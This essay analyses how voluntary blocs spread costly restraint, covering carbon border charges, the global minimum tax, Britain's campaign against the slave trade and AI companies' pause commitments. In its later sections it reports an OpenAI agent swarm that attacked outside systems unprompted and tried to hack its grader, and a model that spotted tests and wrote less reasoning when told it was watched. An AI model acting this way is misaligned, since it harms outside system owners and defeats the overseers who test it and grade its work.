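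The EU's member governments and parliament provisionally agreed on 1 December 2026 that, from 2028, its carbon border charge (CBAM) would cover 417 more products made largely of steel or aluminium. The change is meant to stop importers from avoiding the charge by having the metal turned into simple parts first. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* puts the value of the imports covered at €265 billion a year, up from €111 billion. The deal also includes measures against resource shuffling. The governments and parliament still have to adopt it formally.

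The charge's effect on governments may matter more than its effect on factories. Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. Suppose making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide. At €75 each, the full charge would be €150. If the exporting country charges €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the European bill falls by €40, to €110. The steel costs the same in Europe, but the exporting country's government collects €40 that would otherwise have gone to the EU.

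*EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) lists carbon markets in China, India, South Korea, Turkey and Britain among those the EU recognises. Britain will start its own border charge in 2027 and has also recognised India's carbon market, according to Open Magazine's *India's Carbon Market Wins Recognition*. These countries had other reasons to price carbon, and some began long before the EU's charge existed, so it is too early to say how much of this the EU caused. A government can collect the money that would otherwise go to the EU only by charging its exporters a real price, because the EU does not count free permits.

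The EU's carbon charge puts limited pressure on large countries, though the pressure on individual companies can be severe. A think tank estimates that the Indian exports facing the charge are worth only 0.2% of India's GDP (ETV Bharat, *Why Some Indian Exporters Have To Pay Europe For Carbon Emissions*, 2026). But a stainless steel maker in Gujarat said that some of its smaller European customers had already disappeared (Down To Earth, *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*). India therefore has reason to help its steelmakers deal with the charge, but little reason to change how it generates electricity.

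### Taxing what outsiders leave untaxed

The global minimum tax gives low-tax countries a similar choice between collecting money and letting another country collect it. For decades countries had cut their corporate tax rates to attract companies from each other. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% in every country where they make profits.

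Suppose a group makes a profit of €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside a deduction for local staff and equipment, the group pays €10 million less than the 15% minimum. The low-tax country has the first chance to collect the difference by raising its own tax. If it does not, the country where the group is headquartered can. If neither does, a backstop lets other countries where the group operates divide the €10 million in proportion to the group's employees and physical assets in each.

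The backstop let the bloc tax companies from countries that had stayed out. Germany cannot tax an American parent company on profits in the Caribbean, but it can charge the group's German subsidiary more tax. The company would have to give up its German business to avoid the charge. A low-tax country that keeps its rate at 5% therefore saves the company nothing and gives up revenue.

Several low-tax countries decided to collect the extra tax themselves. Ireland and Switzerland raised the tax on large corporate groups to 15%, and Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one for such groups in 2025. They did so even though a few large economies, including the United States and China, had not adopted the minimum tax.

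The United States, by contrast, was strong enough to win an exemption for its companies. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the minimum tax agreement had no force in the United States, and Congress drafted a tax on investors from countries that used the backstop against American companies. In June the other G7 countries agreed to exempt US-based multinationals, and Congress dropped its plan. In January 2026 the wider group of almost 150 countries behind the minimum tax accepted the exemption.

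Under this arrangement, US-based groups are exempt from both the backstop and the rule for a group's headquarters country. They still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits made inside its borders, including in Ireland and Bermuda. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it lets a company offset low taxes in one country against high taxes in another, so American groups may pay less than their European rivals in some places.

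This is a partial defeat for the bloc. The minimum tax has survived, and most low-tax countries have kept their tax increases. But those increases made sense because another country would otherwise collect the money. That is now less certain for US-based groups, so a country that wants to attract them has more reason to cut its rate again.

### When companies spread the rule themselves

Sometimes a bloc doesn't need to penalize foreign governments, because companies choose to apply its rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the city where the EU has its headquarters, and developed the idea in a 2020 book of the same title. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to meet EU standards. If making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, the company may sell the European version worldwide.

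To hold out against outsiders, such a bloc needs a market that companies are unwilling to leave, regulators who can enforce strict rules, something to regulate that cannot easily move away, and a product that is expensive to make in different versions. In 2023, Apple put the USB-C charging port required by the EU in new iPhones everywhere, because making different phones for different continents would have been inconvenient. Christian Peukert and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites around the time the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. Sites reduced their connections to outside technology companies, including sites that served non-European audiences and were not bound by the law.

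Companies offer different products or terms inside and outside a bloc when this is cheap or profitable enough. Just before the same privacy law took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would not come under it. When an EU law made Apple allow rival app stores on the iPhone in 2024, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU. The campaign groups Public Eye and Unearthed found that companies planned in 2018 to export from Europe more than 81,000 tonnes of pesticides containing chemicals that European farmers could not use.

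EsadeGeo's *Climate Dumping and the Limits of CBAM* (2025) notes that supporters of the carbon border charge hoped for a climate version of the Brussels effect. That is hard to achieve because a steel beam from a clean furnace is much the same as one from a dirty furnace, so the Indian steelmaker can easily make both and send each where it pays best.

The Brussels effect is therefore real but limited. It helps most with rules about a product's design, and much less with rules about how factories make the product. It also stops working if complying costs a company more than it earns in Europe, because the company can leave.

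### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain was the leading slave-trading nation in the Atlantic when it banned its subjects from the trade in 1807. The United States banned the import of enslaved people the following year, but ships from Portugal, Spain and elsewhere carried on. Roughly three million more Africans, about a quarter of the trade's total, were forced onto slave ships before the trade ended in the 1860s.

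The ban put British sugar planters at a disadvantage to rivals in Cuba and Brazil, who kept buying enslaved workers from Africa and took a growing share of the sugar market. For a time Britain protected its planters with much higher duties on foreign sugar, which worked a little like the EU's carbon charge. From 1846 it phased out that protection in favour of free trade, which made sugar cheaper in Britain and brought slaveholders in Cuba and Brazil more customers.

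Britain used money, treaties and warships to stop other countries' slave trade. In 1817 it paid Spain £400,000 for a treaty that let British officers search suspected Spanish slave ships. At first, captains escaped punishment if they had no captives on board when the navy found them. Later treaties let the navy seize a ship that carried the equipment of the trade, such as shackles or far more drinking water than its crew needed. British patrols caught about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people.

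Britain forced some weaker countries to stop trading in slaves. In 1850 its warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized or destroyed slave ships. Brazil passed a tough law against the trade within months, and the number of enslaved Africans arriving fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851. Historians disagree about how much the navy contributed to this, since many Brazilians also feared slave revolts or blamed the slave ships for an outbreak of yellow fever.

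Britain was much more careful with the United States, which refused to let the British search American ships. Slave traders from other countries began flying the American flag. The United States agreed to searches only in 1862, during its Civil War, and the trade to Cuba, the last large market, ended within about five years.

The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that this cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years, and that some 5,000 British people died as a result. Most of the money was lost business, especially in sugar, and the patrols account for only a small part. The exact figure depends on guesses about how the sugar colonies would have done if they could have kept buying people.

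This was the kind of costly restraint that Bostrom worries about, but Britain did not fall behind because of it, and a rough calculation suggests why. Suppose that the British economy would have grown by 2% a year, and that losing 1.8% of its income reduced investment and growth by the same proportion, leaving growth at 1.96%. After sixty years the economy would be only about 2% smaller than without the loss. Britain was also industrialising earlier than its rivals, and after 1815 it had by far the strongest navy in the world, most of which it would have kept anyway.

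Britain could afford the campaign, but Kaufmann and Pape credit domestic politics for its willingness to pay. Protestants outside the established church cared intensely about abolition and wanted to reform what they saw as a sinful country, and at several points governments needed their votes to stay in power. Kaufmann and Pape found little sign that pressure or example from abroad mattered. A bloc may therefore depend on a committed minority at home to keep up a costly restraint, especially one that takes decades to work.

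### What lets a minority bloc spread its rule

An outsider gives in when it loses less by adopting the rule than by staying out. In Barrett's example, each country loses 1 by joining. A penalty of 2 for staying out is enough if it always applies, but not if outsiders can escape it more than half the time. The bloc can reduce the loss from joining, raise the penalty or make the penalty harder to escape.

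A practice is easier to give up when it has a cheap substitute. Manufacturers could cool refrigerators with other chemicals, so giving up CFCs hardly changed how anyone lived. Cuban planters had no equally cheap way to grow sugar without slaves, and they held out for sixty years. This is also why Nordhaus's climate club works at a carbon price of $25 a tonne but struggles at $100. Better solar panels and steel furnaces would help the club more than a higher tariff, because they reduce what every outsider has to give up to join.

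A bloc with a large market can penalize outsiders more, but the penalty depends on how much each outsider sells there rather than on the bloc's wealth. A country that sells most of its steel to Europe has to take the carbon charge seriously, while India can largely ignore it in its national policy. For the same reason, who founds a bloc matters more than how many founders it has, as the difference China makes to the climate club shows.

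Penalties only work on what the bloc can observe. Air samples can reveal CFC-11 emissions, and searching a slave ship can turn up shackles. But the carbon emitted in making steel leaves no trace in the metal, so the EU depends on paperwork and inspectors, and exporters can rearrange their shipments to report lower emissions.

A minority bloc can often impose its rule on weaker outsiders, even those with no good substitute for what they would give up, if it can enforce the rule without their consent. It has to bargain with outsiders as strong as itself. No tax haven had a painless replacement for its low rates, but foreign tax offices could bill the same companies through their local subsidiaries. Britain could stop ships at sea even though their owners would never have obeyed a British law. In both cases the United States was strong enough to refuse, and the bloc had to wait or give it an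 exemption.

These methods are also slow. The Montreal Protocol took 22 years to reach every country, and Britain's campaign took about sixty. The ozone layer could withstand the delay because the damage built up gradually and could heal. A bloc trying to prevent something that only has to happen once, such as the release of an engineered plague, does not have decades to bring in the last outsider.

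## Can AI developers, or AI agents, form blocs that last?

AI developers who fear an irreversible accident cannot wait decades for the last outsider to join them. The heads of several leading companies believe that a badly built system could cause a catastrophe and that their rivals will keep building if they stop. One of these companies, Anthropic, tried to restrain itself before any bloc existed, hoping others would follow.

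### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to block such requests and better protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft. If Anthropic could not have the safeguards ready in time, it would pause development and release.

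*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces the promise's escape clause through its versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version also let Anthropic loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also press the American government to regulate.

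Part of the plan worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require similar policies by law. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, at a cost it considered reasonable. The next levels looked much harder. The research organisation RAND described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and judged that nobody could currently meet it.

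On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected to show its evidence to governments and other developers when a model crossed a threshold, and that they would then act too. But when Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, and it could not show that the risk was high either. By the time a long laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Governments, meanwhile, had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

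Anthropic argued in the policy that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. It said that if it stopped while others carried on, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The promise had not caused any rival to overtake Anthropic, but the company gave it up because it expected to fall behind, which is one of the ways Bostrom thought restraint would end.

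Under version 3.0, Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards whatever happens, but stronger ones, such as protection against state hackers, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead, and it will try to match any competitor whose safeguards work better at a similar cost. Under the old policy, it started with stronger safeguards and could reduce them to its rivals' level. Anthropic also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of non-binding safety goals.

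Critics objected that a promise to pause is supposed to bind a company under this kind of pressure, since a company that would lose nothing by stopping would hardly need to promise. Many people had taken the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. They add that a leading company that stopped at great expense would have given governments a credible sign of danger, but that a report calling the risk unacceptable and then justifying the model's release would not.

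Still, Williams and Freund mildly favour the change. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that would tempt the company to argue that its own model added little to the danger. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but they concede the critics' main point by assuming that the promise would not have held.

Escape clauses also make each company's safeguards depend on the least careful company. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes one that OpenAI wrote in 2025, which lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Suppose that five companies each have a 90% chance of keeping some safeguard if left to themselves, and that each will drop it if any other does. The chance that all five keep it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so each company's chance of dropping it rises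 from 10% to 41%. Anthropic's new rule about matching better safeguards has the opposite effect, but only where matching them is little burden.

### The calls of September 2026

Seven months after dropping its promise, Anthropic was asking the whole industry to slow down. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had already signed an open letter, which Fist and Khan discuss in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. The employees asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

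Two things had persuaded Amodei. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Now, he thought, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

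1. Every leading company gives independent evaluators the access that an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic undertook to do this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

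The evaluators would let members of this bloc check that the others were keeping to the agreement, as shared sales figures did for the citric acid cartel. The companies need their governments' help because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly looks much like a cartel.

Amodei's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, as Alberto describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and Altman promised to let in evaluators too. Musk's idea of pacing was less demanding than Amodei's. He thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

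The two governments that mattered most were hostile. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese complaint had some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wanted any slowdown to keep China from overtaking, and also wanted tighter limits on its access to advanced chips. China was to accept a common limit while the other members worked to keep it behind. An outsider has little reason to join on those terms unless it fears the technology more than falling behind.

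### What the companies and governments did next

The governments have taken a few smaller steps. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord recommended measures like Amodei's evaluators for the whole industry. But in November neither government was willing to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

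Some companies have slowed down a little on their own. OpenAI found that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, and paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve its security and run more tests. Rodriguez reports that the testers then told OpenAI they could not say whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released the model anyway.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on later models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei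 outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Amodei also outlined a law that would bind every leading company. It might make them wait 60 to 90 days instead of 14, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The gap gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a company will accept when its rivals must accept it too.

Even the evaluators have not had quite the access Amodei promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for giving evaluators access, but says neither gives them as much as an employee has, because both companies have trade secrets to protect. This is a problem for the plan, because evaluators who can see less than employees can verify less, and a company will not hold back for long if it suspects its rival is cheating.

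### Stopping alone, on conditions, or together

Writers on AI safety disagreed that autumn about whether a worried company should go further and stop while its rivals continue. Earlier in the year, Scott Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, had made fun of people who treat every proposal for a mutual pause as a proposal to stop alone. His *Against SURA* (2026) addressed people who do propose stopping alone. "SURA" stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness".

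In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the definition of SURA. Under that definition, companies that take the danger seriously must stop regardless of what their rivals do, their employees should quit even if they work on safety, and a country such as the United States should restrict AI even if it expects China to race on. He objects that hardly anyone holds the full version of this view.

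Scott Alexander's first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is one that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves (reply quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He expects that the first will probably not happen, so he wants to protect a fallback he calls Plan C. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful companies widen their lead over the careless ones and pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous. They use their lead to make one system safe, then release it just before the others catch up. A careful company that stops now will have no lead to use later.

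In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies that Scott Alexander attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops training its most advanced models and decides for itself what counts as stopping. It moves its researchers to safety work and products instead of dismissing them, and it resumes training if nobody else pauses.

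This limits what the company can lose. Suppose it leads by three months and stops for six weeks. If its rivals carry on, it loses half its lead, and if they stop too, it loses nothing and everyone gains time. If the company would gain nine times as much from a joint pause as it would lose by pausing alone, the attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance that rivals follow is above 10%.

| Kind of pause | If rivals carry on | What it depends on |
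|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | The company stays stopped | Its example changing the minds of governments or rivals |
| Conditional | The company resumes after a time | Being able to tell whether rivals have stopped |
| Coordinated | Nobody stops until enough have agreed | Verification, and a law that permits the agreement |

Irving argues that persuading a company to stop if others do is no easier than persuading it simply to stop, even though the conditional promise commits it to less. A conditional promise obliges the company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies rarely do. His own plan partly shares this problem, because the company must judge whether its rivals have really stopped before it decides to resume.

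The recent pauses do little to settle this, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made its next step depend on what its rivals did. Anthropic said it would extend its delay if it was dissatisfied with its own progress on safety. The embedded evaluators are slightly better evidence for Irving's view, since Anthropic committed to them unilaterally and OpenAI soon followed. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so a company willing to copy a rival in doing that might still not copy a pause.

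Plan C has its own weaknesses. Buterin points out that in practice it is the same as the openly nationalist plan to build powerful AI before the bad guys do. If three companies each regard themselves as the careful one, all three would speed up under the plan. Plan C also resembles the idea of competing now and acting on one's values later, which does not work for a group whose aim is to avoid a dangerous experiment. Scott Alexander's solution is to stop just short of the danger, which requires somebody to recognise that point in advance. Anthropic's experience is discouraging, because it could not tell with confidence whether its models had crossed much lower thresholds.

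Another key disagreement is how much time a company needs after stopping. Scott Alexander gave a very well executed version of Plan C at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought it wild to expect anyone to solve the problem alone with a six-to-twelve-month lead. If Habryka is right, the careful companies would use up their whole lead and then release a system they still did not understand.

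### How long a bloc could slow down

A bloc's lead depends on who is in it. According to Mathur, Amodei says that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A single company therefore has a few months before another passes it, while a bloc of all the leading American companies might have most of a year. The bloc could be small, since a few companies build nearly all of the most advanced models, but it would have to include every company near the front, just as a cartel needs most of its industry.

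Other estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI are similar. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that a US Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six or seven months. The best open-weight models are also Chinese. Anyone can download and run these models, and nobody can recall them after release, so outsiders everywhere will have what the bloc has now after roughly the same delay.

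Let L be the bloc's lead in months and s its pace as a fraction of its normal pace. If outsiders keep advancing at the normal rate, they catch up after

T = L/(1 − s)

months. With a lead of seven months, a bloc that stops completely has seven months, and one that works at half pace has fourteen. But in those fourteen months it also makes seven months of progress towards the systems it fears. The extra time for safety research is seven months either way, because it can never exceed the lead.

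ChinaTalk argues that outsiders would not keep up their pace if the leader slowed down, because Chinese companies would have less to follow. These companies train their models on the answers of American models (distillation) and use methods that American companies have already shown to work. Without this, they would be thirteen or fourteen months behind instead of six or seven.

Suppose that outsiders could manage three quarters of the normal pace on their own and get the rest by copying, with less to copy as the gap narrows. A bloc with a lead of seven months would then have this long:

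| Bloc's pace | Caught after, if outsiders keep the normal pace | Caught after, if outsiders partly depend on copying |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 7 months | 8 months |
| Half | 14 months | 19 months |
| Three quarters | 28 months | Never |

If outsiders depend on copying, slowing down gains more time than stopping. A full stop now gives safety researchers eight extra months, while half pace gives them almost ten. At three quarters of the normal pace, the extra time has no fixed limit, because the outsiders draw closer but never pass the bloc. The three-quarters figure is invented. If outsiders could manage 90% of the normal pace alone, the bloc could hardly slow down at all without eventually being caught.

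How the bloc slows down also matters. A company can keep building at full speed but hold back each model's release for six months of tests. ChinaTalk expects this to leave the true gap with Chinese companies about the same or even widen it, because they would have to wait six months longer to learn from each model. The delay does little about dangers inside the company, such as a model that helps to design its successor.

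Alternatively, the bloc could limit its members' computing power. If a year of progress normally takes a fourfold increase in computing power, a company that gives up half of its computers falls back by only about six months, though that would still use up most of the present American lead.

None of this provides as much time as some researchers think is necessary. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

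A bloc could also gain time by slowing outsiders. Amodei supports three bills on chip exports to China. The researchers whom Nautilus interviewed suggest a more drastic step, in which the few companies that dominate the supply of AI chips would switch for about ten years to chips that can run existing models but cannot efficiently train new ones. A developer that had not joined the bloc would then run short of chips for training. Unlike a tariff, this would slow even outsiders that sold nothing to the bloc.

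### Groups of copies

AI systems might also form blocs among themselves, without any agreement between their developers. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers this possibility for human minds running as software, like Bostrom's uploads. An employer could train one excellent worker, make a thousand copies for a day's work, and delete most of them in the evening. Minds that objected to deletion would be more expensive to use, so Shulman expected selection to favour "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group.

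In Frank's model, rivalry within a group that has no policing settles at 1 − r, where r is the relatedness of its members. Perfect copies have an r of 1, so they would have no rivalry and need no policing. If their experiences then made them differ until r fell to 0.8, rivalry would rise to 0.2 and the group would lose a fifth of its potential. Policing could recover that loss only if it took few resources.

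However, identical minds can have conflicting goals. A thousand copies of a selfish person would each want to live in that person's house. Shulman's argument depends on selection producing minds that care about the group rather than their own survival.

The incident that alarmed Amodei looks a little like this. He describes the OpenAI agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They also tried to hack into the system that graded their work. Nobody had to breed these agents for generations, since a developer can run many copies of one model. The incident does not show that the agents would stay loyal to each other beyond a single task, or that they did more than behave as if they cared about the group.

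Hendrycks worries about how such groups would treat people. If groups of AI systems compete, those whose members cooperate should do better, as in any case of multilevel selection. But Hendrycks argues that this would lead AIs to cooperate with each other without giving them a reason to cooperate with us. People think slowly and need a lot of supervision and explanation, so a group that included them would lose to one that did not. The simulated villagers of Efferson and colleagues were likewise generous to their own group and stingy with outsiders, who in this case would be people.

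Whether the competing groups consist of AIs alone or of people and AIs together depends on what people contribute. At present companies choose which models to copy, and they mostly choose models that customers find helpful, so selection favours AIs that work well with people. Hendrycks expects competition to gradually push people out of the important decisions. If that happens, the groups that compete will be groups of AIs, and his argument becomes much stronger. If people keep adding something that AIs cannot, the most successful groups will include both.

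### Whether different AIs could trust each other

Copies of one model at least start out alike, but AIs from different developers would need some other reason to trust each other. A common suggestion is that they could prove their intentions by letting each other read their code. Assadi doubts this would be easy, since the same advances may also help an AI hide its intentions. The prize-winning warhead inspection program looked honest to experts who could read every line of it. A modern model is harder to check because it consists largely of numbers whose meaning nobody fully understands.

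The tests on Astra support this doubt. About half the time, the model could tell that it was being tested. When the testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less of that reasoning down, Rodriguez reports. If testers with OpenAI's cooperation could not establish whether Astra was safe, a rival company's agents would have trouble establishing whether it would keep a bargain. Those agents might be better than people at reading other models, but the other models might also be better at misleading them.

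So AIs may easily form blocs with their own copies but struggle to form them with copies of other AIs. That would produce a few large, very united groups, none more united than its rivals. Bostrom's argument is strongest in that situation, because no group could use better discipline to make up for a competitive disadvantage caused by its values.

### An experiment with teams of AI agents

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), Filippo Tonini and Lukas Galke take up the theory of Efferson and colleagues and test how rivalry between teams affects cooperation. They put language-model agents into teams and had them play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents cooperated substantially more when they both interacted repeatedly and competed as teams.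 They were also more willing to cooperate at a first meeting.

This is what the theory predicts, but the agents may have behaved this way for a different reason. The villagers in the simulations became cooperative over many generations, as successful types replaced unsuccessful ones. Tonini and Galke's agents did not reproduce. They had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including much about teamwork and this game, so they may have played the way that writing suggests a team member should. The difference may not matter much to someone who runs such agents, but it means that the experiment does not show selection.

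Agents that cooperate with each other may still cheat whoever set their task. Members of a team could deal honestly with each other while sharing a trick for fooling their supervisor. The agents in OpenAI's swarm seem to have similarly been devoted to the group while attacking their grader. Cooperation among agents therefore doesn't show that they will respect limits set by people, and a close-knit team may even be harder to restrain.

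A developer could respond by using group selection deliberately. It could divide its agents into small, separate teams, shut down any team in which it caught a cheat, and replace that team with a copy of an honest one. But this would also favour teams that cheat without getting caught. Separate teams also cannot share useful discoveries as freely as one large team can, so a competitor that let all its agents work together might finish first.

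## Would coordination last once it covered the whole world?

A bloc that includes every competitor cannot lose to outsiders, because there are none. If a by-law closed all eight of the town's bakeries on Sundays, the six that had already agreed to close would stop losing customers to the other two. But cheating would become more tempting, because a baker who secretly sold bread on Sunday while every other shop was shut would get all of the day's trade instead of sharing it with two open rivals.

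A worldwide bloc would face the same problem, if humanity could create one at all. Waring and colleagues argue that competition between groups, which produced much of the large-scale cooperation in human history, will not produce cooperation on a global scale.

### The one-planet argument

Their argument concerns environmental problems such as climate change, and it has four steps:

1. In the very long run, human societies have changed through competition between groups. This requires a population of groups, so that some can do better than others.
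2. Looking after the whole planet would take global rules and some way of enforcing them. Competition could produce such rules only among many societies that were each the size of a world.
3. Rules for protecting a resource usually arrive after the society that needs them. A continent cannot pass a law on air quality until it has a continental government, and strong fines for pollution are still more common within countries than between them.
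4. Earth has about 200 countries that compete for the same resources. This favours countries that extract more, and leaves little room for agreements to hold back.

If many societies each controlled a separate planet, those that looked after their planets could outlast those that did not. We have only one planet, so this cannot happen.

When everyone belongs to a single group, the covariance term in Price's equation is zero because no group can outgrow another. Only the loss of restraint within the group remains, so restraint declines unless the group can stop its members from profiting when they break the rules.

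Waring and colleagues describe two possible paths. On path A, societies cooperate more with each other and voluntarily build the global rules they need. On path B, they refuse to limit their use of resources, then fight over what is left, and each round of conflict favours more aggressive societies. Path B could end in ecological collapse or, in the very distant future, extinction. Waring and colleagues think path B has evolutionary momentum, although they admit that nobody has enough evidence to say how realistic it is.

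Global rules may also arise without selection. Waring and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out foresight, so people may solve shared problems more readily than the models predict. They also point out that global environmental rules already exist, including the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The Montreal Protocol drew on foresight. Chemists worked out in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and the negotiators of 1987 added trade restrictions to stop a form of leakage they foresaw.

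Foresight does not always favour restraint, though. Søgaard Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring (2024), in *Evolution and sustainability*, distinguish blind forces in cultural evolution, such as chance and natural selection, from deliberate ones, such as learning and creativity. They summarise an argument by Peter Richerson and others that the deliberate forces helped to cause the environmental crisis, because people used their ingenuity to exploit resources for short-term gain. An engineer looking for oil plans ahead just as a climate negotiator does. The one-planet argument therefore does not prove that global rules cannot arise, but it does give reason to expect that competition will often work against them.

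A single world could also improve by failing and trying again. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe "persistence selection", in which unstable arrangements of a system collapse and are replaced until one lasts. For example, the League of Nations failed to prevent the Second World War, and the founders of the United Nations gave the strongest countries a veto partly so that none of them would stay out, as the United States had stayed out of the League. But this process is slow and destructive. It produced two attempts in a century, each after a world war, and it cannot work if a disaster leaves nobody to try again.

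### Williams's rule

The one-planet argument applies a general principle about living things from George Williams, who criticized group selection in the 1960s. David Sloan Wilson calls it Williams's rule in ProSocial World's *Williams’ Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* (2024). The rule holds that a system becomes well adapted at some level only if selection acts at that level, and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine that adaptation. Williams also thought selection between groups was almost always too weak to matter. Wilson accepts the rule but spent decades arguing against this second claim.

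Mites that ride on beetles show how selection between groups can restrain their members. A mite that breeds quickly gains on the other mites even if it harms the beetle. But a community of mites that harms its beetle sends out fewer descendants, so selection between communities favours mites that leave the beetle alone. Wilson found that the mites on burying beetles did not reduce the beetles' reproductive success. This kind of selection needs many communities, so it could not restrain the members of a single bloc that covered the whole world.

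Wilson thinks people could get round this by selecting policies on purpose. They would make the welfare of the whole planet their goal, try different ways of achieving it, and copy the ones that worked. This resembles an experiment by the animal breeder William Muir, who kept hens in groups. When Muir bred from the most productive hen in each group, he was selecting bullies that laid more eggs by stopping the others from laying. After five generations the hens were killing each other and egg production had plummeted. When he instead bred from all the hens in the most productive groups, production rose by 160% in five generations.

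However, Muir did not belong to the groups of hens he selected, whereas the people who would choose policies for the planet belong to countries, parties and companies that stand to gain or lose from the choice. Muir also had many groups to compare. Governments can compare a carbon tax in Sweden with one in Canada, but they cannot compare a world with a global carbon price to one without. Deliberate selection can therefore improve how countries carry out a global rule more easily than it can test the rule itself.

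### A world run like a village

If a worldwide bloc has no outside rivals to select against it, its members have to restrain each other. Wilson and the biologist Dag Hessen think they could learn how from small groups (*Blueprint for the Global Village*, 2014). They point out that a villager who openly cared about nobody else would soon suffer for it, because the neighbours would gossip, keep away and perhaps retaliate. These controls also make it safer for people to trust each other and be generous, because they know that others cannot easily take advantage of them.

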